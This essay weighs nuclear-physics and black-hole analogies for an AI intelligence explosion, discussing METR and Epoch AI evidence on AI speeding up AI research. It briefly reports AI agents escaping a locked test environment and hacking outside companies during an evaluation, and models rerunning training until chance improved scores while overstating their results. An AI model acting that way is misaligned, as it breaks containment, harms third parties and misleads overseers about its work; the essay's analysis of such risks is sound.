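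Ord thinks something like this is plausible. In his scenario, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. He stresses that progress could be dangerous even without this acceleration. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, a decade's progress would take a year.

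The reactor's growth was exponential. Its neutrons did not travel faster as they multiplied, so *k* and the generation time stayed the same. A forecaster who expects growth to become infinite in a finite time has to assume, as Solomonoff did, that each round of improvement takes less time than the last. That assumption has no counterpart in a reactor running at a steady *k*.

### What AI lacks that uranium has

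Physicists can measure *k* because they can count neutrons, and one neutron is much like another. AI researchers have no agreed unit of capability. They disagree about what intelligence is, and even researchers who ranked every AI system in the same order might disagree about the size of the gaps between them.

Ord's example is the Elo scale for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year. Its progress is linear in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year, and nobody can say which description is correct. Singular growth depends less on the scale, because if a number passes every finite level, its logarithm does too. But some measures, such as the average time between errors, can become infinite just because a system stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to a quirk of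 the mathematics of black holes.

The number of rounds also differs. Fermi's pile went through about 16,000 generations in 28 minutes, so even a tiny excess of *k* over 1 had time to build up. If a company takes four months to produce each new model, ten generations take more than three years, and a *k* of 1.0006 would add only 0.6% in that time. The sharp difference between 56 and 57 layers therefore doesn't carry over to AI unless the rounds become very short. Over a few rounds, small differences in *k* hardly matter, and forecasters need to know whether it is closer to 0.5 or 2.

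Another difference is that research ideas may get harder to find. Fermi used up almost none of his uranium in 28 minutes, so the last fission was no harder to cause than the first. The economist Charles Jones included diminishing returns in a model of research that Ord adapts to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

In this version *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run at once. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting it gives an exponent on *A* of:

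*r* = 1 + λ − β

So *r* can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find, if λ is larger than β. The extra AI researchers then more than make up for the harder problems.

Past research gives some indication of whether λ or β is larger. In Jones's equation, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. If software efficiency doubled every year while research labour doubled every two years, λ would be twice β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the two growth rates, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software efficiency has probably been growing faster than the effort required. They infer that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within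 months, even without more computing power.

This is better evidence about AI than any fact about reactors, but it assumes that researchers were the cause of past progress. Researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments, and Eth and Davidson themselves list fixed computing power as a major obstacle. Better data may have contributed a lot too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of methods and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. AI systems can help select and clean data, but it isn't clear how often they could repeat a gain of that size.

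The model also covers only efficiency, which is one part of capability. Running a million copies of a system instead of a thousand would produce far more research labour without making any copy more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a model of an efficiency explosion and suggests it might be a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on intelligence.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

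The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the increase, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times their previous pace without AI's help.

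The estimate is far less precise than Fermi's *k*. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

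A doubling in the pace of research is consistent with both the early stage of a chain reaction and a useful tool that speeds up research once. Forecasters need to know whether the faster research produces AI that speeds up research again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on compounding, which a doubling alone does not establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding removes one reason to expect the process to stall, but it does not show that the faster research has already produced AI that speeds up research again.

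The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on a general index of AI capability roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly linear before and after its speed-up. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later. A chain reaction should produce one speed-up after another, and these data contain only one per company. But Anthropic's faster trend has lasted only about a year, which is too short to rule out another speed-up.

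Results also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three measures has been faster since reasoning models arrived. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The sharpest change is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct piece of text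 grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

Either AI feedback or delayed human research could cause such a bend. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems and then applied a backlog of human ideas, loss would drop steeply without any help from AI. In that case, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep it fast or make it faster. Results from a few more models should help distinguish the two explanations.

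Part of the bend may also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible problem is that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction, the models released before 2026 would seem to have improved less than they did.

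Even an accurate loss curve would not measure capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss leaves this stage out. The trend in loss can also change when the trend in capability does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that two broad indices of capability did not bend when OpenAI's loss did. With these figures, Ord's equation would give a sevenfold acceleration or none, depending on what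 *A* stands for.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can complete a round of the loop by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a better way of training models after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%.

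Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. People would have to spend time checking such work closely. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't fully match the human method's results, even though they had probably seen the method in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. They tested against only one method, and they describe progress as exceptionally fast, so the result may not hold for long.

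It is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a research team without being able to replace it. Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose people still need 40% of a project's original time to choose ideas and check results. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research could go only 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4), because the human steps would limit its pace, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

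Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Rising growth rates alone would not identify singular growth. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become singular. Forecasters would learn more from falling generation times, particularly if the times kept falling after AI had taken over the steps that people do now.

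## Nuclear history as a precedent for AI warnings and risks

Most people who bring nuclear history into debates about AI want a precedent, such as an eminent expert who was wrong or a test that went badly, rather than the equations that forecasters take from Fermi's pile. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project.

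### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's idea

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of British scientists that splitting atoms was a poor way to produce energy. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, then living in London, kept thinking about the remark. While crossing a street that autumn, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction.

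Stuart Russell uses this story to answer people who think superintelligent AI is far-fetched. In an NZ Herald article, he points out that Szilard solved the problem the day after Rutherford's dismissal, and that atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki twelve years later. If the leading authority on the atom could be so wrong about something so imminent, experts who dismiss superintelligence could be wrong too. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but the history is messier than Russell's version.

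Rutherford was discussing reactions triggered by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was right that such reactions could never be an efficient source of energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy, and deliberately talked the idea down because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the energy might come into use before people had learned to live in peace. Motives are hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, forecasters should ask whether experts are candid as well as competent.

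Szilard had worked out what a chain reaction would need, but not how to make one. In his 1934 patent application, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single one, which beryllium turns back into a pair. Each reaction causes at most one more, so the process can't grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy. Physicists didn't discover fission until the end of 1938. Even someone with access to the patent, which Szilard kept secret, would have had little reason in 1934 to expect a bomb by 1945. People who worry about AI later took an interest in his precautions. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace (2014) asked the historian about them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying early efforts to prevent predicted problems.

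A bigger difficulty is that people remember Rutherford's remark because events proved it wrong. Suppose experts dismiss 200 ideas. If they are right 95% of the time, they make ten mistakes, and if they are right half the time, they make a hundred. A speaker needs only one mistake to quote, so the audience learns almost nothing from it about how often experts are wrong.

Nuclear physics also produced warnings that experts were right to reject. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, worried that an underwater atomic test might set off a fusion reaction in the sea. The test went ahead without igniting the sea. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a similar warning from 1975 by Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, replied that Dudley's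 scenario was impossible. People who argue about AI rarely mention either warning.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, recounts how Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about Szilard's chain reaction. Fermi then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The page concludes that even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. But 10% was not necessarily a bad forecast, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen. Rabi objected to treating 10% as negligible when lives were at stake, and his objection applies to AI however often experts are wrong.

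Some of Fermi's defenders suggest that he had reason for doubt, since the Earth had never exploded in a chain reaction. According to the page, however, people can always find equally plausible-sounding arguments against true claims. This reply relies on hindsight. A very similar argument, based on the general stability of matter in the universe, appears in the Manhattan Project's official history against the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and its conclusion was correct.

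The moonshine story also fits the AI debate less well than it used to. In the story, Rutherford is the eminent sceptic and his opponent is a lone visionary, but many AI researchers of similar standing have signed the petition to slow AI down.

### The calculation that the air would not burn

By 1942 physicists were asking whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse:

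nitrogen-14 + nitrogen-14 → magnesium-24 + helium-4 + 17.7 MeV

An energy of 17.7 MeV is millions of times what an atom releases in ordinary burning. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread across the planet. The physicists concluded that it would not, and in July 1945 they carried out Trinity, the first atomic test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a report the following year.

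They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. At such temperatures, electrons give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding air without warming it much. A reaction can spread only if

energy gained from fusion / energy lost to radiation > 1

Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure, they erred toward overstating the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion and that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, they calculated that energy losses would always be at least 1.6 times the gains.

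The margin was that narrow only at around 100 billion degrees, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. The 1946 report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists calculated that the oceans would ignite only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and were set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

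Two critics of the AI debate have drawn opposite lessons from this episode. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski points out that the physicists could trust their prediction because the laws were "straightforward and fairly well understood". He contrasts those laws with the premises behind Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, including that AI will want to improve itself and will be able to do so at electronic speed. Ceglowski thinks that intelligence probably has a natural limit, but that nobody knows how to find it.

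This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents an intelligence explosion as though it followed from physics, but it gives no reason to think AI is safe. The physicists had grounds for confidence because they understood nuclear reactions, and people who understand AI less well than that don't have those grounds.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the term "Compton constant" for this probability, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article from May 2025. Tegmark's own estimate is 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he told companies it was not enough to say "we feel good about it".

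Tegmark's constant is named after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that calculation showed it was slightly less. The Guardian article gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Inside Science quotes Bethe's denial that there was ever such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The 1946 report supports Bethe to the extent that it gives a ratio of losses to gains and no odds of disaster. The figure Buck reported therefore probably never came from a calculation.

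AI companies could produce a probability anyway, but it would depend heavily on whether their reasoning was sound:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a company's safety argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Toby Ord and two colleagues discussed this problem in 2010 when considering risks from particle accelerators.

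A closer imitation of Los Alamos would ask AI companies to list the ways they could lose control of a system, assume the worst wherever they are unsure, and show how much margin remains. They could do this now for some dangers, for instance by testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer even with expert help. But nobody yet knows which two quantities to compare to measure that margin for a system more capable than its developers.

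Zhao, by contrast, wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere's oxygen but ran its test anyway, and he feared that competition between countries would lead to similar recklessness with AI. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* points out that the concern was nitrogen and that the physicists had ruled out ignition before the test. The post slightly overstates the case by putting the risk they faced at zero "with reasonable certainty". Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

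Even so, the episode is poor evidence for recklessness. In Buck's account, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk everyone's lives. Zhao could better support his point about competition with the fact that the Americans, who had started work on a bomb partly for fear of a German one, carried on even though Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942.

### Castle Bravo and the overlooked reaction

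In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, called Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had made a serious mistake about a nuclear reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, when a neutron hits it. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing, but the bomb's fast neutrons turned it into tritium too.

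Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that the unexpected 9 megatons from the Castle Bravo test alone equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number is disputed. Nielsen, who thinks AI may greatly speed up science, uses the test to argue that nature contains dangers that even outstanding scientists fail to anticipate. He argues that faster discovery would uncover more of these dangers, perhaps including cheap "recipes for ruin" that could end civilisation, while society's defences would still develop only as fast as its institutions could act.

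The cause of the error applies quite well to AI. Bravo's designers left something important out of their model, and AI developers have far less complete models of their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, Axios reports. The agents did more than the people running the test had planned for, roughly as the bomb did at Bikini.

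People remember the Bravo test because its error was large and harmful, but about a month later, in the same series, a bomb called Koon produced only about a tenth of its expected yield. The first large hydrogen device, tested in 1952, was roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, as physicists had been predicting for a decade. Together, these tests support wide margins of error in both directions. Bravo's designers misjudged the size of the explosion but correctly predicted what kind of event it would be. Nielsen fears a technology that could end civilisation, which would require a much larger surprise than Bravo's factor of 2.5, so he has to rely on other evidence, such as what biologists are learning about designing viruses.

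Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. That was partly luck. If fusion in air had produced 2.5 times as much energy as the 1946 report assumed, energy gains would have exceeded losses at the highest temperatures, although no bomb could have heated enough air to those temperatures. Method also mattered, because the 1946 report deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, whereas Bravo's designers made a best guess about lithium-7. Later measurements put the true nitrogen figure at less than half of what the report assumed. If Bravo's designers had assumed the worst, they would have counted lithium-7 as fuel and moved people further away.

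An AI company can copy that policy, but it would protect only against the dangers the company has thought of. The 1946 report notes this limit when it mentions the "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some other way.

### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the hydrogen bomb to convey how large the step from human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), to superintelligence could be. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of explosives on Tokyo in 1945. Later that year, the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima had similar destructive power. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the yield by another thousand. "So it will be with AGI and Superintelligence," he concludes.

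The step from atomic to hydrogen bombs resembles the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's forecast, because in both cases the first technology makes the second possible. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat and compress its fusion fuel, and Aschenbrenner expects human-level AI systems to do the research that leads to superintelligence. But people, not atomic bombs, designed the hydrogen bomb, and it took them seven years and a crucial idea from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Aschenbrenner thinks the step in AI could take less than one year, and the nuclear case doesn't support that speed.

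The size of the step is also less simple than a factor of a thousand suggests. The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its yield:

distance ∝ yield^(1/3)

A nuclear bomb with a thousand times the yield has a blast that reaches only ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area. AI's effects might likewise grow more slowly than its measured capability, or they might grow faster, for instance if a small advantage in hacking let one country defeat every other country's defences. Bomb yields don't show which is more likely. Yields also stopped rising after the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever in 1961. Armed forces have since preferred smaller bombs, mainly because accurate missiles made such large yields unnecessary.

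Aschenbrenner's main argument doesn't depend on the comparison with the atomic bomb. He estimates that companies could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, which would increase research effort about a millionfold. He expects this to make progress only ten times as fast, because limited computing power for experiments would be a serious bottleneck, the last tasks might be hard to automate and ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms have been making AI about three times as efficient every year. If the automated researchers made ten years of that progress in one, efficiency would rise 100,000-fold.

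Aschenbrenner estimates that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress tenfold, and he calls this conservative. In Jones's model of research, where the pace of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, his estimate corresponds to a λ of only 1/6, because 1,000,000^(1/6) = 10. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace doesn't test the estimate, because people still do part of the research. The forecast depends on how much bottlenecks would slow research, and the history of the hydrogen bomb doesn't make it more likely to be right.

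### Weapons or power stations

People who argue from nuclear history often assume that AI should be compared to the bomb. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask whether nuclear weapons or nuclear power is the better comparison. The answer affects policy more than any of the historical episodes do.

| | AI as nuclear weapons | AI as nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A rival gains a decisive advantage or uses AI to attack | An operator causes an accident |
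| Who should have it | As few countries as possible | Anyone who meets the safety standards |
| Main policies | Deterrence, treaties, control of materials | Licences, inspections, incident reports |
| Cost of slowing down alone | Possible military defeat | Lost business |
| Cost of too much caution | A rival gets there first | People go without a useful technology |

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads to proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries would deter one another from developing superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt, for instance with cyberattacks on data centres. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes this as roughly similar to mutually assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

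Nuclear deterrence, however, discourages countries from using weapons they already have, and a missile launch is hard to miss. Deterring the development of dangerous AI requires countries to detect a project early, tell it apart from ordinary AI research and agree on what counts as dangerous. Controlling the materials would also be harder. Nielsen points out that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the uranium or plutonium, which the nuclear countries control fairly well. Advanced computer chips are a partial equivalent, but once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it.

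Russell prefers the standards of nuclear power. According to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, he wants regulators to require that the chance of an AI catastrophe stay below 1 in 100 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 300 years to accumulate the three-in-a-million risk that Compton supposedly accepted for a single test. The limit would be hard to enforce because nobody has the data to show that a system meets it. Reactor engineers can use long records to estimate how often pumps and valves fail, then combine the results, but there are no such records for losing control of a superintelligent system. Enforcing the limit today would in effect ban the technology, and Russell may intend that until developers can show that it is safe.

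The two comparisons also lead to different advice for a company or country considering slowing down. If AI is like a weapon, slowing down alone is dangerous, which is why "Pacing the Frontier" calls for an international framework. If it is like a reactor, each operator has a reason to be careful whatever the others do, because an accident would harm the operator responsible. Operators also have a reason to share safety lessons with competitors, since one accident can turn the public against all of them.

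Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or nuclear power depends on how it is used. An AI system that breaks into power grids for an army is closer to a weapon, and one that helps hospitals read scans is closer to a power station, but the same model may do both. Nuclear technology has a milder version of this problem. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so international inspectors check civilian facilities for signs of a weapons programme. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes further enrichment, which inspectors can look for. A model that finds security flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker with no further processing, so an AI licence modelled on nuclear power would also have to control who gets a copy.

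## Stellar collapse, black holes and the singularity

Fusion keeps stars from collapsing under their own weight. When it can no longer support a heavy star, the core collapses in less than a second and sometimes leaves a black hole. Experts on AI often talk about singularities and sometimes about black holes, but hardly anyone seems to have based a forecast on the collapse of the star. People use these images to argue that AI will cross a threshold after which nobody can stop it, that nobody can predict what happens next, or that physics limits how powerful AI can become.

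### How a star collapses

Gravity pulls a star's gas inwards, while heat from fusion in the core creates pressure that pushes outwards. A star at least eight times as heavy as the sun fuses hydrogen into helium, then helium into carbon, and so on through heavier elements until its core is iron. Fusing iron takes in energy instead of releasing it, so fusion can't heat the core any further. Electrons then provide most of the pressure that holds the core up against gravity, because quantum mechanics forbids any two of them from sharing the same state and so they resist crowding.

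Electrons can support only so much mass. In a heavy enough core they move at close to the speed of light, and the energy of a core with *N* protons and neutrons and a radius of *R* is roughly:

*E* ≈ (*aN*^(4/3) − *bN*²) / *R*

The first term comes from the electrons' motion and the second from gravity, and *a* and *b* are combinations of known constants. If the part in brackets is positive, the core expands until the electrons slow down and the two forces balance. If it is negative, the core shrinks without reaching a new balance. The sign changes at *N* = (*a*/*b*)^(3/2), or about 2 × 10⁵⁷ particles, which weigh nearly twice as much as the sun. The full calculation, by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, gives a limit of about 1.4 times the sun's mass.

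Once the core passes this limit, it shrinks from thousands of kilometres across to a few tens of kilometres in less than a second. Electrons and protons merge into neutrons, which usually stop the collapse and form a neutron star. If the remnant is heavier than a second limit, somewhere between two and three times the sun's mass, it becomes a black hole. Nothing inside the black hole's edge, called its horizon, can escape, not even light. The equations of general relativity predict infinite density at the centre. Physicists call this a singularity, and most take it as a sign that the theory no longer applies there.

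### Thresholds for stars and for AI

A star's core grows gradually, and nothing dramatic happens until it reaches the limit. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI could have a threshold like this, but takes its examples from nuclear fission and human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. The page suggests that a somewhat larger AI model might cross a similar threshold, or that crossing it might take a new design and ten years of research.

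Size alone is not a promising guide to where the threshold is. According to the same page, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or about five quadruplings. The models became far more useful, but none of those quadruplings gave them the lead over people that people have over chimpanzees. There could still be a threshold at a larger size.

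Astrophysicists can judge how close a star is to collapse much better than AI forecasters can judge how close AI is to a singularity. A star of 25 solar masses fuses hydrogen for about seven million years, carbon for about 600 years and silicon, its last fuel, for about a day. Anyone who knew which fuel its core was using would know roughly how long it had left. AI forecasters don't know what would similarly show that a singularity was near.

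They do have equations with thresholds, such as Ord's equation for growth, which becomes singular when *r* is above 1. But nobody has derived Ord's equation from an established theory of intelligence, whereas Chandrasekhar could derive the form of his from quantum mechanics and relativity, which physicists had tested on other things. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord stresses that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth that is too slow in one stretch can speed up enough later to make up for it. He would still count an *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

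A threshold calculated from sound physics can still be wrong. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and George Volkoff calculated that a neutron star could have at most about 0.7 times the sun's mass. Astronomers have since found neutron stars with about three times that mass. The calculation left out the forces between neutrons, which help to hold the star up, and any equation for AI progress probably leaves out more than that.

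The existence of a threshold also doesn't determine whether people can stop what follows. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This is a claim about how governments and companies behave, so an analogy with stars or black holes can't support it. Nothing can leave a black hole because nothing travels faster than light, but competitors sometimes agree to hold back. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hope for such an agreement.

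Vinge also allowed that people could influence how the runaway starts, much as a small push can set off an avalanche. He thought the runaway might never happen, and if it didn't, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses the idea of a threshold more cautiously, to argue for acting early. If nobody knows where the threshold is, waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything may leave very little time to act. This argument assumes that crossing the threshold would be dangerous, but it doesn't depend on predicting when that will happen.

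### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this debate through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways they were used to. Vinge writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but the word may have been Ulam's own, because he was summarising the conversation and did not put the phrase in quotation marks.

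Ulam's sentence mentions neither black holes nor intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however small the region around it. Ulam also writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. The technique can't extend a function to a singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a fairly exact metaphor, in which history reaches a point that nobody can forecast from the past.

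Von Neumann kept making forecasts. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the events leading up to the Second World War were amazingly accurate. After the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first use of the idea in print to a January 1983 piece in Omni magazine. Ten years later he presented his essay on the singularity at a NASA symposium. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary technological progress, whereas he himself considered intelligence greater than ours essential. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology.

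He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so the dates don't depend on the metaphor. His "best analogy" was the rise of humans, who can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can in the world. Machines that ran such tests much faster than humans would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He did not define the term by comparing AI to a black hole.

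### What a black hole hides

ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* credits Vinge with comparing the arrival of superhuman intelligence to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The edge of a black hole is its horizon, though, and the singularity is at the centre. Outsiders cannot see past the horizon, but known physics still applies there. An astronaut falling into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy as the sun, would notice nothing special as she crossed the horizon. Physicists can calculate that she would then reach the centre in about a minute at most. Their theory fails only very close to the singularity.

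The horizon limits what outsiders can observe, while the singularity is where calculation fails for everyone. Neither is a good match for the future of AI. People will presumably observe more capable systems as they arrive, and forecasting may get harder gradually instead of becoming impossible at one point. Suppose a forecaster can usually forecast developments in AI five years ahead. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the same amount of progress would take six months, and she could forecast only that far. She could still make forecasts, but she would have to update them much more often.

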